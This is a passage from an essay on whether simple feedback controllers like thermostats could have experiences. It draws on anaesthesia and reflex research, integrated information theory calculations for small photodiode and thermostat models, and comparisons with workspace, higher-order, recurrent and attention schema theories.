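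Each day the researchers warmed the men with a water mattress and hot air until they sweated. They then cooled them until blood flow in a fingertip dropped sharply, and kept cooling them until they shivered, measured as a 25% rise in oxygen consumption. Because skin temperature affects all three thresholds, the researchers reported the core temperature that would have triggered each response with the skin at 35.7 °C.

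All three responses still occurred under full anaesthesia, but the defences against cold started much later. Each extra microgram per millilitre lowered the threshold for narrowing the vessels by 0.6 °C and the threshold for shivering by 0.7 °C, while it raised the threshold for sweating by only 0.1 °C. At 8 micrograms, the vessels would therefore narrow nearly 5 °C lower than usual. (One man received only about half the intended top dose while shivering, because of an error with the infusion.)

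The anaesthetic gas desflurane has much the same effect. Nine volunteers began to sweat at 37.1 °C on average without the gas, and at 38.1 °C on the higher of two doses. The gap between the temperatures at which they sweated and at which their blood vessels narrowed grew from 0.5 to 4.6 °C, so the vessels narrowed at about 33.5 °C instead of 36.6 °C. The volunteers shivered when they were cooled further. According to Sessler, general anaesthetics overall widen this gap tenfold, to between 2 and 4 °C.

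Patients under general anaesthesia can't do things that depend on feeling cold, such as fetching a blanket, but their bodies still regulate temperature automatically, though less precisely. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, lists the loss of this behavioural response among the reasons why patients' temperature can fall below 35.0 °C in the first 30 to 40 minutes of anaesthesia.

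The control may have become cruder because these drugs also act on the nerve cells that set the cold thresholds. This explanation is simpler than supposing that experience normally contributes to the control, since sweating hardly changed even though the volunteers were presumably as unconscious when hot as when cold.

It is harder to be sure that anaesthetized people experience nothing, because they might have experiences and forget them. In the isolated forearm technique, doctors use a cuff to keep the muscle relaxant out of one arm, so that a patient who is aware can still move that hand. When Sanders and colleagues (2017) tried this on 260 patients shortly after a breathing tube was inserted, 4.6% squeezed a hand on request. Patients who respond rarely remember it afterwards. It is therefore unwise to assume that every anaesthetized patient is unconscious, but it would be surprising if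 all five men in the propofol study were awake each time they shivered.

General anaesthesia gives better evidence here than spinal or epidural anaesthesia, even though patients given a spinal or epidural are awake and can answer questions. Sessler reports that these patients typically become too cold without sensing it. Their defences against cold still work above the numbed region, but start at a temperature about 0.6 °C lower. Emerick, Ozaki and colleagues (1994) suggest that this happens because mostly cold receptors fire steadily at ordinary leg temperatures. Blocking the nerves from the legs therefore removes mainly cold signals, and the hypothalamus responds as if the legs were warmer than they are. The block thus alters the input to the automatic system as well as what the patient feels, which complicates the comparison.

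### The cerebellum

The cerebellum, a densely folded structure at the back of the brain, suggests that the small size of reflex circuits doesn't fully explain why people don't feel their reflexes. Azevedo and colleagues (2009) counted the cells in four men's brains and found averages of 69 billion neurons in the cerebellum, 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, and fewer than a billion in the rest of the brain.

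Much of what the cerebellum does is feedback control with learning added. For example, when the head turns, a reflex turns the eyes the other way to keep the view steady. If the image still slips across the retina, the cerebellum uses the slip as an error signal to adjust the strength of the reflex for the next time. People report a steady view and are unaware of the adjustments.

A few people are born without a cerebellum. *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu et al., 2015) describes a 24-year-old woman who went to hospital with dizziness and nausea. She had not walked unaided until she was seven or spoken intelligibly until she was six. As an adult she walked unsteadily and slurred her words slightly, but she was fully oriented, could describe her symptoms, and had a husband and a daughter.

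Adults who lose the use of the cerebellum to a stroke, a tumour or an injury become clumsy and unsteady. Some also have trouble with planning, language or controlling their emotions, so the cerebellum does more than coordinate movement. But they still see, hear and feel pain. The neurologist Gordon Holmes recorded a patient with damage on one side who said that he moved his good arm without thinking but had to think out each movement of the other, which his cerebellum had once helped control unconsciously.

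This evidence differs from the evidence about reflexes. It shows that the rest of the brain can support experience without a cerebellum, but not that a cerebellum has no experience of its own. If it had some, a patient who lost it would have nothing to report missing. The evidence does show that a brain structure can have an enormous number of neurons and still make little obvious difference to whether a person is conscious. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014), which sets out integrated information theory, attributes such differences to how the parts are connected. This bears on the reply to Chalmers that a thermostat is too simple, because a large number of parts alone is unlikely to supply whatever the thermostat lacks.

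### What follows from the unfelt loops

The argument from reflexes runs as follows:

1. The blood-pressure reflex, the pupil's response to light and the automatic control of body temperature are all feedback control.
2. People in whom these loops are working can report no experience of the control itself.
3. Therefore feedback control is not sufficient for experience that the person can report.

The conclusion is well supported, but it doesn't apply directly to thermostats, because nobody thinks a thermostat has experiences it can report. The argument counts against the thermostat only if we also assume that a person could probably report any experience that a control loop in their body had.

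That premise is open to doubt, because people answer questions using networks in the cortex that have no direct access to most of what happens in the brainstem or spinal cord. If the blood-pressure reflex had its own experience, the person's reports would not include it, just as they would not include a neighbour's headache. Chalmers's double-aspect principle, in its unrestricted form, implies that such experiences exist, because the states of a reflex affect what happens next, just as those of a thermostat do.

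In 1853 the physiologist Eduard Pflüger put acid on the skin of headless frogs and found that they wiped it off with a leg, and that if he removed that leg they tried the other. He concluded that the spinal cord was conscious. The philosopher Hermann Lotze replied that the cord might only be repeating what it had learned while the brain was attached. More recently, Muehlhauser (2017) asks in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* whether the gut's nervous system might deserve moral concern in its own right. It could keep coordinating digestion even if its main connection with the brain were cut.

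### Experience without report

There is good evidence that people can have experiences they are unable to report. Birch describes the case of Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 developed an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and was unresponsive for about five months. Her carers presumed she was unconscious and did not explain her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, by keyboard, she described how frightening and painful the treatment had been.

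In 1960, the psychologist George Sperling showed people grids of letters for a twentieth of a second. They could name only about four letters from a grid of twelve. But if a tone sounded just afterwards to indicate which row to name, they could name about three of its four letters, whichever row he chose. The philosopher Ned Block infers that they had seen nearly all the letters but lost most of them before they could report them. Others think that people experience only a vague impression of letters until the tone directs their attention to a row.

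Both cases involve people whose brains can, at other times, produce reports of similar experiences, and Bainbridge eventually told her own story. No one has ever become able to report any experience their pupil reflex might have.

Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020), in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, consider more extreme cases. They define an island of awareness as a stream of consciousness that receives nothing from the senses or the body and can't be expressed through movement. Their candidates are brains kept alive outside the body, brain tissue grown in a laboratory, and a hemisphere that surgeons have disconnected from the rest of the brain to stop severe epilepsy. After this operation, called a hemispherotomy, the disconnected hemisphere often stays in the skull with its blood supply intact. The patient can still talk using the other hemisphere, but can't report what happens in the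 disconnected one.

The disconnected hemisphere is a serious candidate for consciousness because the same kind of tissue supports experience in the other hemisphere. Colombo and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of ten children who had had the operation. While the children were awake, the isolated cortex produced slow waves like those of deep sleep, even months or years after surgery. This makes awareness there less likely but doesn't rule it out, because people also dream during sleep.

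A reflex has both an input and an output, so it is not an island in this sense. It is also a weaker candidate than the hemisphere, because neither the reflex nor anything much like it is known to produce reported experience. The literature on islands therefore shows that unreported experience is possible, but gives little reason to expect it in the circuit that controls the pupil. Some theories do allow for it. According to Oizumi and colleagues, a system can divide into one major conscious unit and several minor ones that don't overlap with it, so one brain could contain more than one subject.

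Anyone who uses this objection to defend the thermostat also has to accept that each of us contains a great many subjects of experience. If any feedback loop has experience, then so do the loops in our bodies, and we fail to notice them only because they can't tell us about themselves. This view is not contradictory, but it is a lot to believe without evidence of even one such subject.

The objection weakens the argument from reflexes more if people would be likely to report feeling nothing even if feedback were enough for experience. Someone might start with a credence of 1% that feedback is enough. If it is not enough, we should expect people to report feeling nothing, so we can give those reports a probability of 1. If feedback is enough, the probability of the same reports depends on whether a loop's experience would become part of the person's. Someone who thinks it usually would might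 put that probability at only 0.1. Dividing 0.1 by 1 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which lowers their credence to about 0.1%. Someone who thinks the experience would probably stay hidden might put the ratio at 0.8, which lowers their credence only to about 0.8%.

The second figure seems closer to the truth for the pupil and the severed spinal cord, where we already know that little or nothing reaches the parts of the brain that produce reports. The reflexes are therefore strong evidence that feedback control does not explain human experience, but much weaker evidence that a feedback loop on its own feels nothing.

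## What integrated information theory calculates for a two-part device

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the psychiatrist and neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has developed with colleagues since the early 2000s, identifies the amount of a system's consciousness with a number, Φ (pronounced "phi"). One can in principle calculate Φ from how the system's parts affect one another, without any report of what the system feels, so the theory can be applied even to a reflex. Φ is above zero for some very small feedback loops, including one that detects temperature.

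### One bit, and a million separate bits

In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) imagines a person and a photodiode (a simple light sensor) facing a screen that switches between light and dark. The person says "light" or "dark", and the photodiode beeps or stays silent. Both tell the two conditions apart, but presumably only the person sees anything. Tononi suggests that they differ in how many alternatives they rule out. The photodiode has two possible states, so entering either one generates log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information. A person who sees a light screen also rules out a blue screen, a chequered screen and every frame of every film, which generates far more information.

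A camera sensor made of a million two-state photodiodes has 2^1,000,000 possible states, yet nobody thinks a camera sees, so having a lot of information can't be enough for consciousness. Tononi points out that the camera would work just as well if someone cut the chip into separate photodiodes, because no photodiode affects any other. By contrast, disconnecting the parts of the brain that support consciousness has disastrous effects. He concludes that consciousness depends on the information a system has as a whole, beyond what its parts have separately.

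In 2004 Giulio Tononi measured integrated information by dividing a system in two, feeding random signals from each part into the other, and adding up the bits that got across in both directions. Φ was the total for the division where the fewest bits got across relative to what the parts could carry.

According to the same paper, no experience accompanies the brainstem circuits that regulate blood pressure, because they work as small modules with little connection to the rest of the brain. This isolation would explain why the person doesn't feel them. But under the theory's rules, a module with its own Φ should have a little experience of its own. In IIT 3.0, the 2014 version of the theory, Oizumi and colleagues accept this consequence and allow that a brain's minor conscious units may include many such circuits.

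### From axioms to a number

IIT 3.0 starts from five claims about experience, called axioms, that its developers consider self-evident:

- Experience exists.
- It has structure, as when someone sees a red triangle and a blue square.
- It is specific, because each experience differs from all the others one could have had.
- It is unified, so that seeing a red triangle is more than seeing a colourless triangle plus a red patch.
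- It is definite, with some things in it and others outside.

Each axiom then becomes a requirement on the physical system that has the experience. The third, for example, requires the system's parts to constrain one another's past and future states.

This is a different notion of information from the one that Brette criticized for needing an outside observer. Lombardi and López (2018), in *What Does 'Information' Mean in Integrated Information Theory?*, argue that information in IIT is best understood as causal, so that one discovers it by intervening on a system's parts. A difference counts only if it makes a further difference within the system. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

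1. Choose a candidate set of elements, and hold everything outside it fixed in its actual state.
2. Put the set into each of its possible states in turn, and record which state follows.
3. For each element, and each combination of elements, work out how probable its present state makes each possible previous state of the set, and each possible next state. These are its cause repertoire and its effect repertoire.
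4. Split these causes and effects up in every possible way, and find the split that changes the repertoires least. The size of that change is φ ("small phi"), taken from the cause or the effect, whichever is smaller. If several groups of elements could serve as the cause or effect, keep the one with the highest φ.
5. Divide the whole set in two and replace all the signals that cross the divide in one direction with noise. Do this for every division and both directions. Φ is the loss from the least damaging cut.
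6. Do the same for every other set that overlaps this one. Only the set with the highest Φ is conscious.

An AND gate, which turns on only when all its inputs are on, illustrates the third step. If a gate with three inputs is on, all three must have been on, which is one of eight possible input states. If it is off, the inputs could have been in any of the other seven, so the gate carries much less information about its causes.

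In IIT, an element or combination with φ above zero is a "concept", though no thinking is involved, and the winning set is a "complex". To belong to a complex, a part must both affect the rest and be affected by it. Oizumi and colleagues compare a part that fails this test to an employee who transcribes recordings of a company's board meetings. The board affects the employee's work, but an employee who can't respond isn't really part of the board.

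The last step, exclusion, deals with the boundary problem. A thermostat together with a sofa has no higher Φ than the thermostat alone, because cutting off the sofa would lose nothing. But exclusion also has odd consequences. In an example from Schwitzgebel, which Cerullo (2015) cites in *The Problem with Phi*, a tiny organism becomes part of someone's brain. If brain and organism together had a higher Φ than the brain alone, the person would at once cease to exist as a separate subject, though they might notice nothing and behave as before.

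### The smallest conscious photodiode

Oizumi and colleagues apply the method to a photodiode with two elements, a detector D and a predictor P. D receives a signal from each of two outside light sources and one from P, and turns on if at least two of the three are on. P copies whatever D did one step earlier. Once on, the device therefore needs less light to stay on than to turn on, which is a form of hysteresis.

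When exactly one of the two lights is on, D already has one of the two signals it needs, so it copies P, turning on if P is on and off if P is off. P also copies D in this case.

If D is on, P must have been on one step ago. Without knowing D's state, we would give P an even chance of having been on. IIT 3.0 measures the difference between two probability distributions as the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one into the other, multiplied by the distance moved. Here, a probability of ½ must be moved a distance of 1, from "P was off" to "P was on", so the difference is ½. Knowing D's state also changes the distribution for P's next state by ½. Separating D from P removes both differences, so D has a φ of ½, and so does P. Together, D and P imply nothing beyond what each implies separately, so the device has exactly two concepts.

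Replacing D's signal to P with noise leaves D with no effect within the device and P with no cause. A concept needs both a cause and an effect, so this cut destroys both concepts. The loss from each concept is its φ, which is ½, multiplied by the distance of its repertoires from total ignorance, which is ½ for the cause plus ½ for the effect. The total loss is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. Cutting the signal from P to D causes the same loss, so Φ is 1, the value that Oizumi and colleagues report.

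Their result is for one light. The same update rule also determines what happens with no lights and with two, and the first and last rows of this table are derived from it:

| Outside lights on | D at the next step | Does P affect D? | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | No | 0 |
| One | Same as P now | Yes | 1 |
| Two | On | No | 0 |

With no lights on, D gets at most one signal and stays off regardless of what P does. With two lights on, D turns on regardless of what P does. In both cases, the least damaging cut, which replaces P's signal to D with noise, changes nothing. Under IIT 3.0, the device has an experience only when the light is at the middle level, where D's next state depends on P.

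### An experience without heat or cold

A two-state temperature detector with the same wiring has the same two concepts and the same Φ. According to Oizumi and colleagues, it would also have the same experience, which they describe as "it is like this rather than not like this". In IIT, the quality of an experience depends only on how a system's parts constrain one another, and here D and P constrain each other. Balduzzi and Tononi (2009) explain in *Qualia* that a photodiode has no mechanism for distinguishing light from heat, so it might as well be a temperature sensor.

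According to IIT, the device's experience is the same whether D and P are both on, both off or in opposite states, whereas Chalmers suggested that a thermostat might have a different simple experience in each of its states. If the device controlled a heater, heating would feel no different from not heating. It is hard to see how such an experience could be unpleasant, since nothing in it changes when something goes wrong.

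The first and last rows of the table make suffering still less likely. If the two outside signals stand for warmth, the room is too cold when neither is present and too warm when both are. Φ is zero in both cases and above zero only in between, when the temperature is acceptable. So even someone who accepts IIT 3.0 has no reason to think that this device suffers from the cold.

### One-way devices

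Oizumi and colleagues also describe a photodiode without feedback. Its detector responds only to outside light and drives an output element that sends nothing back. The detector has no cause inside the device and the output has no effect there, so the two don't form a complex and Φ is zero. For the same reason, Φ is zero for any network in which signals travel in only one direction, however large it is.

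Two systems can therefore behave alike while only one of them is conscious. Oizumi and colleagues compare a network with feedback, which has 17 concepts and a Φ of 0.76, with a larger one-way network that gives the same outputs for at least four time steps. The one-way network stores earlier inputs by passing them along a chain of elements. A one-way imitation of a thermostat could work the same way, but it would lose its bit once the room had stayed between 19.5 and 20.5 °C for longer than its chain could store an input. The real thermostat keeps its bit for as long as the room stays in that range.

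Critics use such pairs in the unfolding argument. If two systems always respond the same way, no experiment on their responses can show that only one is conscious. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, replies that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, which nobody could do after replacing their brain with an unconscious copy. That may be a fair answer for experiments on people, but it doesn't help with photodiodes, because nobody can take a photodiode's point of view.

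The exclusion of one-way devices is also newer than the theory. In 2004 Tononi gave an example of four elements connected in a one-way chain and assigned it a Φ of 10 bits. Applying the successive published definitions to two-state elements gives these values:

| Definition | Sensor that drives a switch, one way | Two elements that copy each other |
|---|---|---|
| Tononi, 2004 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
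| Balduzzi and Tononi, 2009 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Oizumi and colleagues, 2014 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is not in bits because the 2014 version measures distance differently. In 2008, in a passage that Cerullo quotes, Tononi wrote that a binary photodiode "enjoys exactly 1 bit of consciousness". In the 2014 version, a photodiode without feedback has none. The new rule follows from a stricter reading of the unity of experience, but no observation of a photodiode prompted the change, so the current version's result for such a device deserves little weight.

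### The thermostat on the wall

IIT applies to elements with definite states and known effects on one another, and a wall thermostat doesn't come divided into these. The result depends on how one divides it. The following values come from applying the rules of IIT 3.0 to four simple models:

| What one counts as the system | How the parts affect one another | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Strip and contacts, ignoring the magnet | One way | 0 |
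| The switch as a single element with one bit of memory | It affects only itself | None; single elements don't qualify |
| Contacts and magnet as two elements | Both ways, but only in the middle band | 1 in the middle band, otherwise 0 |
| Switch and room | Both ways, if the heater can control the room | 1, otherwise 0 |

The second model fits the device best. Between the two thresholds, the switch keeps its present state, so its memory amounts to a connection from the switch to itself. IIT 3.0 excludes single elements because they can't be divided into parts.

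In the third model, the magnet holds the contacts closed, and it can do so because they are already closed. This loop has the same structure as D and P, with the room's temperature in place of the two lights. But the method requires setting each element independently, and the magnet's pull depends on the width of the gap between the contacts. One can't combine a closed gap with a weak pull without rebuilding the device. The contacts and the magnet are therefore better understood as one element described in two ways.

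The fourth model covers the whole loop. The room is either cold or warm, and each time step is long enough for the heater to warm it. A cold room turns the switch on, and turning the switch on warms the room. The room and the switch determine each other's next states just as D and P do, so Φ is again 1. Φ falls to zero on a night so cold that the heater makes no difference, or on a summer day when the room stays warm anyway. It would also be zero with a time step of a millisecond, because the heater can't noticeably warm a room that fast. In this model, the conscious thing would be the whole loop rather than the thermostat alone.

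Real temperatures also vary continuously. Danilczuk, Pokropski and Suffczynski (2026) point out in *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network* that the method requires discrete states, and that nobody knows in advance how finely to divide a continuous quantity. They studied three simulated neurons whose voltages vary continuously. Dividing each voltage into just 100 levels would give the network 100³, or a million, possible states, far too many for the calculation, so they reduced each neuron to on or off.

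IIT's official rule is to use whichever scale of space and time gives the highest Φ, but Danilczuk and colleagues note that nobody can feasibly search all the scales. A thermostat's metal strip contains a huge number of atoms that push and pull on their neighbours. If they had a higher Φ at some microscopic scale than the switch does at its own, the experience would belong to the metal under IIT's exclusion rule. A spoon might then have experience too, as it might under phenomenal bonding.

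The simulated network also behaved like the photodiode in one respect. Φ was zero when the connections between the neurons were very weak or as strong as the study allowed. It was mostly above zero at intermediate strengths, where each neuron's behaviour still depended on the others. With a fourth element that sent random signals to the network but received none, Φ for the enlarged system was always zero. Likewise, a temperature sensor that responds to the room but receives nothing back from its controller would not belong to a complex with the controller.

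### What the 2023 version changes

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues revised the formulas again in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023). *System Integrated Information* (2023) sets out the axioms, which now include a separate one for intrinsicality, the claim that experience exists for itself. The new version also uses its own measure to identify the conscious system. *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body* (2025) calls this measure maximal system integrated information. The photodiode's value of 1 was calculated with the old formula, so it does not apply to IIT 4.0.

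The reason for taking two-unit systems seriously is the same in IIT 4.0. *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0's Realist Idealism* (2023) notes that IIT 4.0 presents its requirements as jointly sufficient for any physical system to be conscious. The requirements include no minimum size, so two units that meet them count as conscious under the theory.

The simplest description of a wall thermostat is a single unit, and whether the theory attributes experience to it could depend on a technical decision about which cuts the method allows. None of the axioms requires a conscious system to have more than one part. If the method allows cutting a unit's connection to itself, then cutting the thermostat's makes a difference, but only between 19.5 and 20.5 °C.

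Under IIT 4.0, according to *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body*, a system that is not a maximum exists, at best, only from the perspective of some conscious being. If the thermostat is not conscious, then it is only a collection of parts that people find it useful to treat as a single thing.

### Aaronson's grids

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found that some simple networks have an enormous Φ under IIT. One is a square grid of XOR gates, each of which turns on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Cerullo reports that Φ grows without limit as the grid gets larger, so a big enough grid would have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing complicated. Aaronson thinks this is enough to refute the theory.

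Tononi agreed that the grid would have a high Φ and concluded that it would be conscious. He replied that he and many others find it intuitive that a grid or even a photodiode could be conscious, and that a fundamental theory can in any case overrule common sense. Physicists sometimes accept very strange consequences of a theory when it has made precise and surprising predictions that turned out to be right. Aaronson argues that a theory of consciousness should first prove itself on clear cases, and that the photodiode can't count as evidence for it because nobody can check the photodiode's experience. He is right, because calculating the photodiode's Φ shows what follows if IIT is true but gives no reason to believe IIT.

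### Could another theory explain as much?

Cerullo questions whether the clear cases support IIT either. IIT explains why surgery that separates the two hemispheres seems to produce two streams of consciousness, and why people can lose the cerebellum without losing consciousness. To show that this is weak evidence for IIT, he invents a rival theory on which consciousness is the amount of information travelling in circles. It explains both findings equally well, because each separated hemisphere has its own loops and the cerebellum's modules have few connections through which information could circulate.

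Defenders of IIT can answer that the theories disagree elsewhere. In IIT, silent neurons contribute to experience as long as they could fire and affect others, whereas in Cerullo's theory information has to be moving to count. Albantakis says that researchers are now testing the prediction about silent neurons. IIT also predicts that changing the connections within the main complex should change a person's experience even if the activity stays the same. Confirming either prediction would support IIT over theories based on activity, but it would not show that a loop of two elements is enough for experience, since the people in the experiments have billions of neurons.

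Cerullo also argues that Φ measures "protoconsciousness", meaning experience without any cognition. He says most neuroscientists are interested in consciousness that comes with awareness, memory and planning. This distinction reduces the disagreement about what researchers should study, but it doesn't settle whether a thermostat could feel anything. A photodiode that had experience but no cognition would still be conscious in Nagel's sense, because there would be something it is like to be one.

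His remaining objection comes from Chalmers. Suppose surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with devices that do the same job but take their instructions by radio from a one-way computer program. IIT implies that the person's consciousness disappears, gradually or suddenly, while they go on saying that everything seems normal. Functionalists find this incredible, but it is less so to someone who already thinks consciousness depends on physical causes and not only on behaviour.

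### More than one value of Φ

The rules don't always give a single value of Φ. The fourth step keeps the cause or effect with the highest φ, but two of them can tie, and the choice between them can change Φ. Jake Hanson and Sara Walker have argued that this happens often, and that for some networks the rules allow both zero and a positive value. That would be a problem for the theory because it identifies consciousness with Φ, so the rules wouldn't settle whether those networks are conscious.

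The two-element photodiode does not have this problem. D and P are each other's only possible cause and effect, so there are no alternatives to choose between, and the photodiode's value of 1 is unambiguous within IIT 3.0. The problem matters more for larger controllers, and it is a reason to doubt that the formula measures something as definite as the presence of experience.

### Is the theory scientific?

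In September 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. Michał Klincewicz and others repeated the charge in 2025, objecting that the theory's central claims are untestable and lead towards panpsychism. Tononi and colleagues published a reply the same year.

Albantakis, who helped to develop IIT, describes a weak and a strong version of the theory. The weak version is the claim that measures related to integrated information track consciousness in people, and the strong version is the claim that every experience is identical to the cause-effect structure of some system with maximal Φ. Researchers have tested the weak claim by stimulating the cortex with magnetic pulses and recording how the activity spreads. According to Oizumi and colleagues, the results show that integration breaks down in deep sleep, under several anaesthetics and in some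 patients with brain damage, and that it recovers when consciousness returns.

Only the strong claim implies anything about thermostats, and these experiments give it little support, because almost any theory on which consciousness requires widespread communication in the brain would predict the same results. Calling all of IIT pseudoscience still seems too harsh, because its developers state their assumptions precisely enough for critics to calculate the awkward consequences, and some of its predictions about people are testable. On panpsychism, Albantakis replies that IIT is far from attributing consciousness to everything. The calculations above support her, since IIT attributes no consciousness to a photodiode without feedback, and attributes some to one with feedback only at one level of light.

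### Must every complete theory have a smallest conscious system?

Albantakis also defends the photodiode by a more general route:

1. A complete theory of consciousness states conditions that are necessary and sufficient for any physical system to be conscious.
2. Some simplest possible system meets those conditions.
3. Anyone who accepts the theory must therefore accept that this system is conscious, however unlikely it seems.

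She adds that it is unscientific to set a minimum size or complexity just to avoid an uncomfortable result. Defenders of other theories resist calling very small networks conscious, and she thinks they should explain what those networks lack.

The argument is right that a theory's supporters can't accept its conditions for consciousness and then deny that a system meeting them is conscious. It also assumes that the conditions are sharp. Albantakis says it either feels like something to be a system or it does not, but Schwitzgebel denies this. If he is right, there may be a range of borderline systems and no simplest conscious one.

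Even if the conditions for consciousness are sharp, the argument doesn't show that the simplest conscious system is nearly as simple as a thermostat. The simplest system that can fly under its own power needs wings, a rotor or something else that produces lift, and nobody thinks that requirement is arbitrary. Similarly, a theory could require a lot of machinery for consciousness, as long as it explained what each part contributes. The simplest conscious system under that theory might then be an animal with a brain, or a single living cell.

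## Workspace, higher-order, recurrent and attention theories, and the small network argument

Under integrated information theory, a loop of two elements can be enough for consciousness. Four other prominent theories require more elaborate machinery, and a wall thermostat has almost none of it. But an engineer could meet most of their requirements, taken literally, with a handful of parts, so these theories are less help in judging controllers slightly more complicated than a wall thermostat.

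### What each theory requires

In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialized modules for tasks such as vision and movement. They work in parallel, mostly without our awareness, and compete to place information in a shared workspace that holds only a little at a time. Information is conscious while it is in the workspace, which broadcasts it to the other modules so that the person can describe it, remember it and act on it.

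Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe a pattern in brain recordings that they call ignition. About 250 milliseconds after a stimulus that a person notices, activity suddenly amplifies itself and settles into a sustained state across much of the brain. A stimulus that the person misses produces only a local wave that quickly dies away.

Higher-order theories, which the philosopher David Rosenthal developed from the 1980s, require a representation of a representation. A person sees something consciously only if they also represent themselves as seeing it. *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) illustrates this with a masking experiment. The experimenter flashes an arrow and then, almost at once, a second arrow that hides it. People report seeing only the second arrow, but they identify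 its direction faster if the hidden one pointed the same way. On a higher-order theory, their brains represent both arrows, but they represent themselves as seeing only the second.

According to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, visual processing is unconscious at first, as signals from the eye sweep forward through a series of visual areas. Consciousness arises when later areas send signals back to earlier ones, so that areas specializing in different features can exchange information. Lamme connects this exchange with how people group edges and patches into objects. As Doerig and colleagues present the theory, recurrent processing is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness.

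The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who proposed attention schema theory, defines attention broadly, as selecting some of the available information for deeper processing. In his theory, the brain also keeps a simplified model of its own attention, much as it keeps a model of where its limbs are. This model leaves out the neurons and depicts attention as something intangible inside the person. Graziano thinks people who say they have indescribable inner experiences are reporting the contents of this model. For him, the question about a thermostat would be whether it contains such a model.

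The wall thermostat compares with these requirements as follows:

| Theory | Requirement | Does the wall thermostat meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Several specialized processors working in parallel | No, it has one sensor |
| | Competition for a workspace of limited capacity | No, the strip has no competitors |
| | Broadcast of the winning information to many processors | No, the contacts control only the heater |
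| | Ignition | Only crudely, when the magnet snaps the contacts shut |
| Higher-order | A state that represents the world | Arguably, since the strip's shape varies with the temperature |
| | A further state that represents the first one | No |
| Recurrent processing | A forward pass from input to later stages | Yes, from the strip to the contacts |
| | Signals from later stages back to earlier ones | No, unless the magnet's pull counts |
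| Attention schema | Selection of some information for deeper processing | No, there is only one signal |
| | A simplified model of that selection | No |

The thermostat fails every theory on at least one central requirement. Its magnet's action resembles ignition in that a tiny movement near the threshold tips the contacts into a stable new state, but a mousetrap also changes state this way. In the brain, ignition matters because it makes information available to many processors, whereas the thermostat's signal affects only one thing. Chalmers's argument left open whether a signal with a single destination could count as available to the whole system. In global workspace theory it can't, because the workspace exists to let separate processors share information.

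### Feedback through the room

The feedback loop between a thermostat and its heater doesn't meet Lamme's requirement, because recurrent processing goes back over an input that the system has already received. If someone sees a picture for a fiftieth of a second, for example, later visual areas can still be sending signals about it to earlier areas after the screen has gone blank. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, point out that a neuron's membrane holds a signal only briefly, whereas people may become aware of a stimulus several hundred milliseconds after it appears. Some recurrent connections are therefore needed to keep the information available for long enough.

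The thermostat does not process a reading again after responding to it. At 19.5 °C the contacts close and the heater starts, and some minutes later the strip responds to air at 19.8 °C, which is a new measurement of a room that has changed. People also have feedback loops that run through their surroundings. Someone who turns towards a noise changes what they hear next, but the turn of the head is not recurrent processing in the auditory cortex. Herzog and colleagues themselves model a thermostat as a feedforward network of two neurons, one for the sensor and one for the heater switch.

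Lamme's theory concerns signals that pass between different stages of perception. The magnet and the contacts form a single element, so the small loop between them is not recurrent processing in his sense. It would count if recurrent processing included any physical feedback.

The loop through the room is more relevant to a fifth theory, the sensorimotor theory of Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, which treats an experience as something a person does. To feel that a sponge is soft, for example, is to be mentally ready to confirm that it will give way when pressed. According to Doerig and colleagues, a thermostat would be conscious if the theory required only a loop between sensing and acting. But O'Regan and Noë also require attention and planning, and a thermostat isn't ready to confirm anything. If the heater breaks, the contacts stay closed while the room gets colder.

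### How small can a conscious network be?

Herzog and colleagues noticed that a few neurons could satisfy most of the theories then on offer. They gave several examples:

- If recurrent processing is enough for consciousness, two neurons that send signals to each other are conscious.
- If synchronized firing is enough, three interconnected neurons are conscious.
- If it is enough for competing neurons to settle into a stable exchange with their inputs, seven neurons will do. Three receive the input, three compete and one controls how close a match must be.

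Doerig and colleagues add an example for global workspace theory, in which two outer neurons connect to a small recurrent workspace. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, describe how such a network might work. Two sensory neurons each respond to a different input. Both feed a workspace of two neurons, one of which controls what gets in while the other processes it. The processing neuron sends its output back to both sensory neurons and on to a fifth neuron, which moves a robotic limb.

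The small network argument then runs as follows:

1. According to some theory, a certain mechanism is sufficient for consciousness.
2. A network of a few neurons can have that mechanism.
3. No network that small is conscious.
4. Therefore the mechanism is not sufficient, and the theory is false or incomplete.

The argument does not show that the mechanism is unnecessary. Herzog and colleagues think attention, recurrence and complexity all matter for consciousness, but something has to be added to them. They consider the obvious additions and find that small networks can have those too. A second small group of neurons can supply attention through one extra input. Cognition does not seem to be the missing ingredient either, because a pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people do, presumably without consciousness. Size alone seems irrelevant, since a line of 10 billion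 neurons, each connected only to its neighbours, has no obvious advantage over a line of three.

Herzog and colleagues describe a nine-neuron network that scores highly on a measure of complexity that Tononi and Gerald Edelman published in 1998. The score is higher for a group of neurons that has many internal states and only loose connections to everything else. The nine neurons form three such groups of three. Each neuron's state consists of *p* bits, and the neurons in a group agree on one bit at a time by majority vote. They take 100 milliseconds over the first bit, 50 over the second, 25 over the third, and so on. The total is 200 × (1 − 1/2^*p*) milliseconds, which is always less than 200. With ten bits, each neuron has 1,024 possible states, and the group still agrees within 200 milliseconds. Adding bits can therefore raise the score as high as one likes without adding neurons.

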